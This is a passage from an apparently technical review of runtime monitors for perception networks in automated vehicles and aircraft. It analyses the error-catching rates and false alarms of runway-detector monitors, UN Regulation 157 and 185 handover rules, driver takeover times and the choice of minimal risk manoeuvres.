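Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks. In the most favourable tests, the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no label for, so every answer to them was wrong. Even then, a perfect OOD monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more when the images were damaged or an attacker had altered them. The ranking of six real monitors also changed depending on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or detecting errors, so a maker who picks the monitor with the best OOD score may not get the one that catches the most errors.

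### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues scored their three runway monitors against the detector's errors. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector, which they trained further on runway images. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of them in the training data. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely enough.

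The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Each image has exactly one runway, so the detector's reported recall of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%. The two figures probably come from slightly different settings. The ODD monitor checked the landing cone, the OOD monitor checked four image statistics, and the out-of-model-scope monitor checked values inside the network. The table scales the results to 1,000 images.

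| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 21% |
| ODD + model scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% |
| OOD + model scope | 71 | 131 | 202 | 26% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

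With all three monitors, the system rejects 408 images, and only about a quarter of those alarms are justified. It accepts the other 592 and gets 105 of them wrong. The error rate among accepted results is therefore 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without any monitor.

Picking 408 images at random would catch about 82 errors, while the monitors together caught 97. Individually, the ODD monitor caught 46 errors, against 41 expected from picking the same number of images at random. The OOD monitor caught 41 against 39, and the model-scope monitor caught 40 against 21. Of the three, only the model-scope monitor is clearly better than chance on this test set.

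Dario and colleagues see the results as evidence that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. But the combined gain is 97 and the sum is 127, which is not very close. The argument is also weak because three monitors that rejected images randomly and independently would also mostly catch different errors.

The ODD monitor rejected about 205 images in 1,000 for being outside the landing cone, and the detector got 159 of those right. It is debatable whether these 159 rejections were false alarms, because nobody designed the detector for those positions. But the detector was wrong on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% inside it, so an image's position inside or outside the cone does little to predict whether this detector will get it wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical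 use.

### Blur that the monitors catch and blur that they miss

A second experiment used test images damaged by brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog or noise, each at three strengths. The aircraft's position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage, and the experiment tested only the other two monitors. At medium strength, defocus blur and frosted blur gave very different results, shown here per 1,000 images with both monitors running.

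| | Defocus blur | Frosted blur |
|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 421 | 386 |
| Errors caught | 421 | 112 |
| Errors missed | 0 | 275 |
| Correct results rejected | 579 | 214 |

The monitors caught every error under defocus blur by rejecting every image. That is a reasonable response when the detector is wrong 42% of the time, but it amounts to switching the detector off. Under frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, the detector was wrong nearly as often. The monitors missed 71% of those errors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 126 errors, more than the monitors did. Frosted blur probably leaves enough sharp changes between neighbouring pixels for the edge count to look normal.

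The model-scope monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, did badly on damaged ones. Under the strongest noise, the detector made 816 errors in 1,000 images and this monitor caught 47 of them, while the OOD monitor rejected everything. These results support checking the image before it reaches the detector, as Dario and colleagues do.

### False alarms per hour

A low false-alarm rate per image can still produce many false alarms when the monitor runs continuously. At ten checks a second, a monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 in 1,000 is a false alarm, that makes 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds. If the motorway car leaves its ODD once in ten hours of driving, its driver would get 360 false alarms for each real exit. Researchers often use thresholds that allow even higher rates. *EvoEye* (2026), which tests monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software, sets them for false-alarm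 rates of 1% and 5%. At ten checks a second, these would mean 360 and 1,800 false alarms an hour.

An obvious remedy is to respond only to three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in a billion

With 36,000 chances an hour, that is one false response in about 28,000 hours.

But false alarms usually have causes that last longer than a tenth of a second. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception in automated driving, contrasts two reasons why a car may misjudge the position of an oncoming vehicle. Errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one image to the next, whereas a reflective surface on the other vehicle causes the same error in image after image. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in 3.6 runs, averaging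 ten alarms each, and 81% of runs reach at least three. The car would respond falsely about 2.9 times an hour, some 80,000 times as often as it would if false alarms were independent.

The rule also delays real alarms. The third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car doing 130 km/h travels 7 m in that time. If the monitor has only a 50% chance of catching the problem in each image, it needs an average of 14 checks to get three alarms in a row, during which the car covers about 50 m. If it misses the problem because of a lasting condition, such as frosted blur, more checks won't help.

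An alarm can also be correct but too late, which per-image counts do not show. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors on robots controlled by learned models, and compared the time of each alarm with the last moment at which the robot could still recover. Each monitor was too late in more than half of the runs where this comparison was possible, although in many of these runs the chance to recover had ended early.

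### Tests on driving data and in flight

The runway figures are not unusually bad. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a detector that finds road users with lidar, which measures distance by laser. They tested it on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They counted a frame as bad if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. Of 6,019 test frames, 918 were bad.

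To catch 95% of the bad frames, the monitor had to flag 75.9% of the good ones. It would raise about 870 justified alarms and 3,870 false ones, so the alarm would be on in almost four frames out of five. At a setting that catches half the bad frames, it flagged 23.9% of the good ones, and 27% of its alarms were justified. Treating low detector confidence as the warning sign did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is usually very confident about at least one of them.

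Using four frames instead of one slightly raised the probability that the monitor ranks a random bad frame above a random good one, from 0.686 to 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor as one low-compute signal among several, which seems right.

The drone tests by Torens and colleagues look much more encouraging. They made 12 flights, 11 of them over mannequins, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Across all flights, 74% of the detections were correct and the detector found 51% of the mannequins. Counting only images inside the ODD, the figures rose to 96% and 87%. The written limits therefore separated good conditions from bad ones, which the landing cone hardly did. One reason is that six of the flights deliberately broke a limit by a wide margin, for example by flying at 80 m when the limit was 50 m, or tilting the camera by 45° when the limit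 was 10°. The difference would probably be smaller for a drone that strays just past a limit. The comparison also does not show how many correct detections the monitor would discard in normal use.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Many researchers choose the threshold that gives the best F₁ score, a common measure of accuracy that counts a missed error and a false alarm equally. Few makers of cars or aircraft would accept that. Let C_miss be the cost of a missed exit, C_stop the cost of a needless stop, and q the probability that the car is outside its domain. An alarm is worth raising when

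q × C_miss > (1 − q) × C_stop

which is the same as

q > C_stop ÷ (C_miss + C_stop)

If a missed exit is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should respond as soon as q exceeds 1 in 501, or about 0.2%.

Most monitors produce a score that is not a reliable probability. Engineers can instead try many thresholds on labelled data and choose the one with the lowest total cost:

residual hazard × C_miss + availability cost × C_stop

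We can use the same sum to compare whole monitors. For the runway detector, it includes the losses from accepting a wrong result and from rejecting a correct one. Rejecting every image is also an option, but it discards 798 correct results in every 1,000.

| Cost of a missed error ÷ cost of a needless rejection | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | No monitor |
| 1.7 to 3.9 | Model scope |
| 3.9 to 4.7 | ODD + model scope |
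| Above 4.7 | Reject everything |

On these figures, using all three monitors is never the best choice. It beats the best pair only when a wrong runway position is more than 4.9 times as bad as a lost image, and above that ratio it is better not to use the detector at all. During a landing, a wrong position is surely more than five times as bad as one lost image, so this detector needs to improve before any of these monitors can make it worth using. The calculation is harsh on the detector, because the test counts a slightly misplaced box as an error and a real landing system would combine many images.

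It is hard to decide how much weight to give missed exits and false alarms. A needless stop on a motorway can cause a crash, so a false alarm should count partly as a safety risk. Guerin and colleagues found the same problem in a test of emergency landings by drones. When the monitor rejected a good landing site, the drone's best remaining option could be to stop its motors and open a parachute, and in some cases the monitor reduced safety.

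Errors also differ in their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures a phantom object by the speed the car would lose and a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. A maker who gives all errors equal weight when tuning a monitor may therefore accept many false alarms to catch mistakes that hardly matter. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more direct method, which is to replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary interventions it makes.

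### Tuning on artificial corruptions

Real failures are rare and expensive to collect, so engineers often tune monitors on digitally damaged images. This works only if the artificial damage affects the model as real conditions do. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, average accuracy on artificial damage correlated at 0.76 with accuracy in real bad weather and darkness. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did. These results concern the models' accuracy, and monitors may behave differently, but there is little reason to trust a fog threshold tuned only on artificial fog.

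Even among artificial corruptions, a threshold may not carry over from one type to another. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor that adjusts a detector's threshold to the damage in the image. For glass blur, the chosen threshold was off by 0.011 on average when the training data included that corruption and by 0.110 when it didn't. Leaving noise out of the training data made little difference. In fog, the adjusted threshold did slightly worse than a fixed one even when the training data included fog, because it was too low and let through too many false detections.

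Artificial failures can also be too easy. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, report a monitor for another runway detector that ranks a failure above a normal image with a probability of 0.96. They made the failures by cropping the images so that all four corners of the runway were outside the picture. The score shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is there, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would flag an image in which the detector places a visible runway a few pixels too far to the left. At long range, such an error can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

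Torens and colleagues instead created a physical fault by putting three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens. The edge value was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others, so any limit between the two would have caught every blurred image. The runway monitor also counts edges, yet it missed most errors under frosted blur. Success with one kind of blur is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will work with another, and a sensible test measures the monitor on types of damage that were not used to tune it.

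A threshold also needs checking in actual use. *RESCUE* set one robot monitor to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but it gave 26.5% in the test runs.

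## Warning before the boundary and handing over control

The motorway car covers 36 m every second at 130 km/h, and a driver who has been reading needs time to put the book down, look around and steer. The time available depends on how early the car can detect that it is about to leave its ODD.

### Known, forecast and sudden exits

Before the trip starts, the car's map already shows where the mapped motorway ends. A warning 10 km before that point gives the driver more than four and a half minutes to take over. An error of 15 m in the car's position hardly matters at that range, but an outdated map does, because it won't show roadworks that started that morning. Road operators can provide this information by publishing lane closures as data, provided crews report when they actually start work.

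Rain can be forecast, though less precisely. Suppose a weather feed shows a band of heavy rain 20 km ahead, moving at 40 km/h towards a car travelling at 130 km/h. They will meet in about seven minutes. If the radar image is five minutes old, the rain is 3.3 km nearer than it appears, which still leaves almost six minutes. The feed can't show whether more than 10 mm/h will fall on this stretch of road. The car could therefore tell the driver that a handover is likely in a few minutes, and issue the demand only when vehicles already in the rain, or its own sensor, confirm the rate.

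A car often gets no advance warning of fog banks or missing lane markings, because its own sensors may be the only source of information and they cannot detect these conditions from far enough away. A report from a vehicle 1 km ahead would give the motorway car almost 28 seconds, but on an empty road at night there may be no such vehicle. Road operators can put visibility sensors on stretches where fog is common. Worn lane markings are easier to warn of, since any camera-equipped car that used the road last week could have reported them.

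The same hazard can fall into different categories depending on the information the car has. Roadworks, for example, are a known exit if the operator has published them and a sudden one if not. Better data can turn some sudden exits into known ones, which is probably the cheapest way to improve a handover.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car that keeps its lane automatically must return control to its driver. It distinguishes two kinds of event. A planned event, such as leaving the motorway, is known in advance, for instance when the driver switches the system on. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening".

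For a planned event, the car must issue its transition demand early enough that, if the driver never responds, the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) will stop it before the event. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand on detection. Bad weather such as the rain front counts as unplanned, but the regulation doesn't specify whether a forecast six minutes ahead counts as detection. The regulation also requires every demand to leave "sufficient time" for a safe handover, which a demand issued on detection cannot guarantee.

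The car must also demand that the driver take over for some reasons unrelated to the road. It must do so if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, unbuckles the seat belt, operates the indicator, or presses the brake or accelerator harder than a set threshold. It must also do so immediately if a failure stops the system from meeting the regulation.

The demand then follows a fixed sequence:

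| Time from the start | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, with a sound, a vibration or both; switches off films and other entertainment on its own displays; keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the MRM if the driver has not taken over |

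The car may slow down during the demand but must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example to avoid an obstacle. The ten seconds are a minimum, so a maker can give the driver longer. If the car or its automation has a severe failure, the MRM may start at once.

A driver can take over by switching the system off with a dedicated control, which must resist accidental presses and work only when the driver has control of the steering. The driver can also steer firmly enough to override the system, or brake or accelerate while holding the wheel. Once a demand to take over is under way, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver counts as attentive if the system detects that they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head mainly towards the driving task.

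A driver who brakes hard without holding the wheel has not taken over. The car responds to the brake, but it keeps steering and issues a transition demand. This seems right, because otherwise a startled driver could brake and leave nobody steering.

These rules belong to the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, which raised the speed limit for such systems from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a log of changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements. Their summaries cover data recording, electromagnetic interference, the system's status after a restart, and lane changes, but not the 4-second or 10-second limits.

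### The time budget at 130 km/h

How far the motorway car travels before it stops, if its driver never responds, follows from those ten seconds and the rate of braking. The United Nations rules ask the car to aim for no more than 4 m/s² during the MRM. With v as the speed in metres per second, the total distance is

distance = 10v + v²/(2 × 4)

At 130 km/h, v is 36.1 m/s. The car travels 361 m during the 10-second demand and another 163 m during 9 seconds of braking, so it needs 524 m and 19 seconds. If it also takes 2 seconds to detect the exit, that adds 72 m and brings the total to 596 m.

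The car can easily give enough warning before the end of the mapped motorway. It could start the takeover demand 600 m before the end and stop in time. It could also give the driver a full minute, travelling 2,167 m, and then brake gently at 2 m/s², stopping in another 326 m. The demand would then have to start about 2.5 km before the end, and the only drawback would be losing about a minute of automated driving.

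A car that discovers an exit with its own sensors may reach the boundary before the driver can take over. For a top speed of 130 km/h, Regulation 157 requires the car to detect objects at least 150 m ahead. That figure assumes braking at 5 m/s², which takes 130 m and leaves 20 m, or about half a second, to react. The distance is enough to stop for an obstacle, but at 130 km/h the car covers it in 4.2 seconds, so it cannot complete a ten-second handover before reaching the boundary.

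### Fog at 200 m

Suppose the motorway car detects a fog bank 200 m ahead, and visibility inside the fog is only 50 m. At 130 km/h, it reaches the fog in 5.5 seconds. If it kept its speed throughout the demand, it would be 161 m inside the fog when the MRM started and would stop 324 m inside. For most of that distance, it could not stop in time for a stationary lorry in its lane.

The whole sequence fits within 200 m only at about 60 km/h:

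| Speed | Ten-second demand | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The most immediate remedy is to brake while the demand is running, which Regulation 157 allows. To stop within 50 m, with a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², the car must be travelling at 59 km/h or less. If it starts braking one second after detecting the fog, it can reach that speed at the edge by slowing at 3.2 m/s². If the driver still hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car stops 79 m inside the fog instead of 324 m. But it brakes fairly hard in front of drivers who may not have noticed the fog.

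The maker could also raise the threshold at which the car responds to falling visibility. The earlier monitor responded at a reading of 230 m, which allowed for a sensor error of 20 m and for visibility that fell by 5 m per second during a 2-second delay. To finish the handover and the stop before visibility reaches 200 m, the delay has to include the extra 19 seconds:

threshold = 200 + 20 + 5 × (2 + 19) = 325 m

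This works for fog that thickens gradually, but it makes the car hand over control in many conditions it could have handled. It doesn't help with a fog bank that has a sharp edge. An outside report would help, but it has to reach the car at least 524 m before the fog, plus the distance the car covers while processing the report.

The system could instead skip the ten seconds and brake immediately, stopping the car in 163 m. Regulation 157 permits an immediate MRM only after a severe failure. That restriction makes sense here, because a car stopped in its lane at the edge of a fog bank is a serious hazard, and the driver might have taken over after three seconds.

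The best remedy is to extend the ODD so that the car can drive slowly in fog. A car that can continue safely at 59 km/h can give its driver a minute or more to take over, instead of ten seconds. This requires better sensors and a lot of testing, but a car designed for 130 km/h on public motorways will eventually encounter fog. If it then depends on the driver responding quickly, its ODD is too narrow for its speed.

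Missing lane markings are less urgent if the car can follow its map and the vehicle ahead for a while, as in SAE's example. The maker then has to establish how far the car can travel without markings before it drifts out of its lane. At 130 km/h, that distance would have to be at least 361 m to cover the 10-second demand for the driver to take over.

### What the 2026 rules add

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two regulations, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type. It is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. The other is a global technical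 regulation, which can also apply in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Regulation 157 will remain in force, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt a lane-keeping system from it once an authority has approved the system under the new regulation. For a time, two cars with equivalent lane-keeping systems may therefore have to meet different handover rules.

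The new rules separate features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to drive, from those that do not. If a feature relies on a fallback user, the car must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT. If there is no fallback user or they don't respond, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

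The early 2026 draft of the global regulation required continuous checks that the person was "awake" and "correctly seated". In comments to the US government, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' group, supported the principle but objected that the draft did not define either term clearly. It took "awake" to mean not sleeping and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls. It also pointed out that driver-monitoring cameras work less well in some lighting and with some glasses. The objection to the wording is fair. Like "heavy rain" in an ODD, the terms are vague enough that two manufacturers could set very different limits on how far a seat may recline and both claim to comply.

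Regulation 185 also includes a check on gaze. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment requiring the person's gaze to be directed to "the" area relevant to the driving task, where the earlier draft had "a" relevant area. The accompanying guidance, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, defines one area with several zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the person may need to have looked at only one zone or at several.

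This is more flexible than the check in Regulation 157, which tests for attention to the road ahead or the mirrors, but it could also be weaker. If the takeover message appears on the instrument display and a manufacturer argues that one zone is enough, a driver might pass the check just by reading the message. For a handover at motorway speed, a sensible manufacturer would require the driver to look through the windscreen and in at least one mirror.

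### How long people take

Studies of takeover usually measure how long people in a driving simulator take to resume control after the car has driven itself for a while. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the average times from 129 such studies. People responded faster in more urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone, or doing a task that required looking away from the road. The analysis found no consistent effect of age.

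The result for handheld devices exposes a gap in Regulation 157. When the car issues a demand to take over, it switches off any film playing on its own display, but it can't switch off a phone the driver is holding.

But averages are a poor basis for a time budget. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time had a wider spread of times, so a demanding task delays the slowest drivers more than the average driver. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, after they had either watched the system or read a magazine. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 939 m in 26 seconds. Some people were probably slow because they saw no reason to hurry, but a driver approaching a planned exit is in the same position. A ten-second demand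 would have ended in an MRM for the slowest, which is another reason to give a minute's notice where the map allows it.

Drivers also need time to drive well after they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) measured how steadily people steered after a simulated car handed over control, and found that they took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle. The motorway car would travel about 1.3 to 1.4 km in that time. The driver also has to work out what is behind the car, what the traffic ahead is doing and why the car is handing over control. Someone who grips the wheel and glances at the road can satisfy Regulation 157 within two or three seconds without knowing any of this.

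Cameras can't confirm that a driver is aware of the road, because they only detect where the driver is looking. EUR-Lex's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who remains in charge, states that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. Regulation 157 allows a steering aid that fades out gradually after the handover, which may help the driver steer steadily but not restore awareness. Announcing the exit early and explaining the reason is more useful, because it draws the driver's attention back while the car is still driving itself.

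Sleep makes all of this worse, since people are often slow and confused just after waking. Regulation 157 is meant to keep drivers from falling asleep. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. When it deems the driver unavailable, it must immediately give a distinctive warning and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a transition demand.

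Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car last detects signs that the driver is available. If the car uses the full time allowed at each step, it could take 30 seconds to treat the driver as unavailable, 15 to issue the demand and 10 to start the MRM. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost 2 km in those 55 seconds. That is acceptable if the car stays inside the ODD. But if it enters fog 20 seconds after the driver falls asleep, it will demand a takeover from a sleeping driver it still counts as available.

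Simulator results may also be optimistic about ordinary drivers, because participants usually expect something to happen, and someone whose car has driven well for six months may not. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, warns in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* that drivers become less attentive as a system becomes more capable. It was criticising systems that drivers must supervise at all times, which is harder than waiting for a request. But drivers who are rarely asked to take over get little practice. Planned exits help, since a commuter who takes over at the same junction every evening is also practising for an unexpected request.

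### Lights, sounds and vibrations

Each kind of alert can fail for a different reason:

| Alert | Main advantage | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or text on a display | Can show what is wrong and what to do | The driver is looking elsewhere or has closed their eyes |
| Sound | Reaches the driver wherever they are looking | Headphones, loud music or poor hearing |
| Vibrating seat | Works in a noisy car | The driver is leaning forward or out of position |
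| Vibrating steering wheel | Directs attention to the control that the driver needs | The driver's hands are off the wheel |
| Short jerk of the brakes | Everyone in the car feels it | May startle following drivers |

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual request or none at all, which supports using more than a display. But sounds and vibrations carry little information. A driver can't tell from a buzzing seat whether the lane is closed or the seat belt is undone, so the display is still needed. Regulation 157 also combines these signals. It requires a visual signal plus sound or vibration from the start and, within four seconds, an alert that the driver can feel. For a sudden exit, there is little reason to delay the vibration, since the car can travel 144 m in four seconds.

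People also respond less to alerts that are usually needless. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a task that alarms interrupted, and varied the share of alarms that were real. Most students responded to alarms at about the rate that they were real, so if a quarter were real, they answered about a quarter. People who respond this way and can't tell real alarms from false ones miss about three-quarters of the real ones. A driver would learn to ignore a monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms for each real exit, as the one in the earlier example did.

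The experiment doesn't transfer directly to a car, because a driver who ignores a transition demand ends up stationary on a motorway. Drivers may instead learn to grab the wheel and glance up just long enough to silence the alert, which the car would record as a quick and successful takeover. Makers should therefore measure how well people drive in the half-minute after a handover. They should also reserve the full demand for cases in which the driver has to act, and use a milder notice for something like rain that might not arrive. If every possible exit produced the same alarm, drivers couldn't tell which exits were urgent.

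### Alerts to remote operators

A driverless car has no driver to warn, so it may call a remote operator, who looks through its cameras and either advises it or takes control. Draft UN guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), mentions remote intervention as one way for a vehicle to follow instructions from police officers and other road safety agents. At first, the operator is even less aware of the situation than a driver who has been reading, because they were not in the car and may have been helping a different one just before.

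The operator may also be busy. Suppose five operators look after 100 cars, each car calls once every 50 minutes on average, and a call takes two minutes. That makes two calls a minute, enough to keep four of the five operators occupied. If calls arrive independently and their lengths vary as standard queueing formulas assume, 55% of calls wait, and the average wait across all calls is 66 seconds. A sixth operator reduces the average to 17 seconds.

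But cars in the same city don't call independently. If fog makes 30 of them call at once, and each call takes two minutes, five operators answer the first five immediately and the last five after ten minutes. The average wait is five minutes, and a sixth operator only reduces it to four. A control room with enough staff for an ordinary day can therefore fail when many cars leave their ODD together.

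Better alerts can shorten the queue. The software can combine 30 calls about the same fog bank into one, and can put a car that is blocking a tram line ahead of one waiting in a car park. It can also call before the exit if a map or forecast shows one ahead. But the operator is still not a reliable safeguard for a moving vehicle, because a car at 130 km/h travels 614 m during even an average wait of 17 seconds. The car must be able to reach a safe state without an answer from the operator, who helps it afterwards.

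## Choosing and carrying out a safe stop

If nobody takes over, the motorway car has to reach a safe state by itself. A stop in its own lane is only one way to do that. Its options, from the least disruptive to the most, are:

| Option | What the car must still be able to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Drive normally within tighter limits | The fault may get worse |
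| Drive to a parking place | Drive for several kilometres and find a free space | Long exposure to the fault |
| Leave the motorway and stop | Change lanes and follow a slip road | The slip road may be outside the ODD |
| Stop on the shoulder | See beside and behind itself, and steer across | There may be no shoulder, or something may block it |
| Stop in lane | Stay in its lane and brake | Fast traffic comes up from behind |
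| Brake hard | Brake | Following drivers may react too late |

The first option is not a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), also called ISO 23793-1, limits MRMs to cases in which the automated driving system cannot continue driving. A short wait inside the operational design domain for the weather to change is not an MRM either.

Slowing down also takes time to work. When rain starts, a gap to the vehicle ahead that was safe in the dry becomes too short. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* proposes two thresholds, one based on whether the car could still brake in time if the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop, and the other on how long the car will take to be safe again. Suppose the motorway car is 40 m behind a lorry and now needs to be 55 m behind. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the lorry, it will take 7.5 seconds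 to open the gap. The maker has to set the longest acceptable time, beyond which the car starts an MRM.

Hard braking is rarely the safest choice. ISO describes the MRM as a way to stop as safely as achievable, not as quickly as possible. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway, and another car follows 65 m behind at the same speed. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 4 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 54 m and stops in time. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car can brake at only 6 m/s², the driver needs 81 m and hits the automated car. Hard braking makes sense when there is an obstacle ahead, but ISO leaves such braking to a separate collision-avoidance function, which keeps running during the MRM.

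### Why a hierarchy of safe states

No single kind of stop suits every failure. A car designed to stop only on the shoulder has no plan for a bridge without one, but always stopping in lane adds needless risk where there is a shoulder. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar and colleagues (2021), therefore argues for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions (MRCs), so that the system can respond to many different degradations.

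The name "minimal risk condition" (MRC) makes some of these states sound safer than they are. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that an MRC is only the least risky state available in the situation, which may still be unacceptable. An engineer who treats every MRC as safe has no reason to prefer stopping on the shoulder to stopping in the lane.

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society commentary suggests judging the result by comparing the "attainable" MRC, the best this ADS can manage, with the "expected" MRC, the best a fully working ADS could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both are a stop in lane, because no system could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the attainable MRC is still a stop in lane, but the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder, so the ADS has failed.

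The distinction also matters for the automation levels. If the MRC were whatever state a system can reach, any car that stopped in its lane when the driver didn't respond would qualify as level 4. The argument is strong, although the commentary concedes that the boundary between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) uses a simpler hierarchy with two categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". The consortium prefers parking but accepts a stop in path when an axle breaks, redundant sensors contradict one another on a large scale, or a flood or fallen tree blocks the road. It asked standards bodies to settle when a car should give up on parking and stop where it is.

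### Matching the stop to what still works

An MRM begins when something has gone wrong, so the car will probably have less information than usual. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) advises developers to compare the information the sensors can still supply with the information the manoeuvre needs. An in-lane stop needs a view ahead and the position of the lane. A stop on the shoulder also needs a view to the side and behind.

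*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* turns this comparison into a calculation. Each sensor gets a score between 0 and 1 for its contribution in a given direction, and the scores combine as

combined score = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

Suppose a camera with a score of 0.6 and a radar with a score of 0.5 both cover the area beside and behind the motorway car on the shoulder side. Their combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the camera fails, the score drops to 0.5, which is 63% of the original. If the maker requires 70% for a move onto the shoulder, the car can no longer make that move, even though its forward sensing is unchanged, but it can still stop in its lane. The scores are engineering judgements rather than probabilities, and the formula doesn't account for dirt that covers both sensors at once.

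The same method applies to computers, power supplies, brakes and steering. The weakest of these systems determines where the car can stop. For example, a car with no power for its steering cannot reach the shoulder, even if its sensors work perfectly.

The paper's most useful point is that how much spare equipment a car needs depends on what the maker wants it to do after a fault, as well as on the fault itself. If the car should carry on slowly after losing a computer, it needs a second one that can drive, but if it only has to stop, something much simpler will do. The paper tests its method on a made-up vehicle, where removing parts saved little, while moving and merging them cut the lifetime cost by 5.55% without breaking the safety constraints. Because all the inputs are invented, these savings don't carry over to any real car.

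### When driving on is safer than stopping

A car that can still move has to weigh the danger of standing still against the danger of driving with a fault. All the figures in this example are invented. The motorway car can stop in its lane, where it would wait 20 minutes for help with a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 per minute:

20 × 1/10,000 = 0.2%

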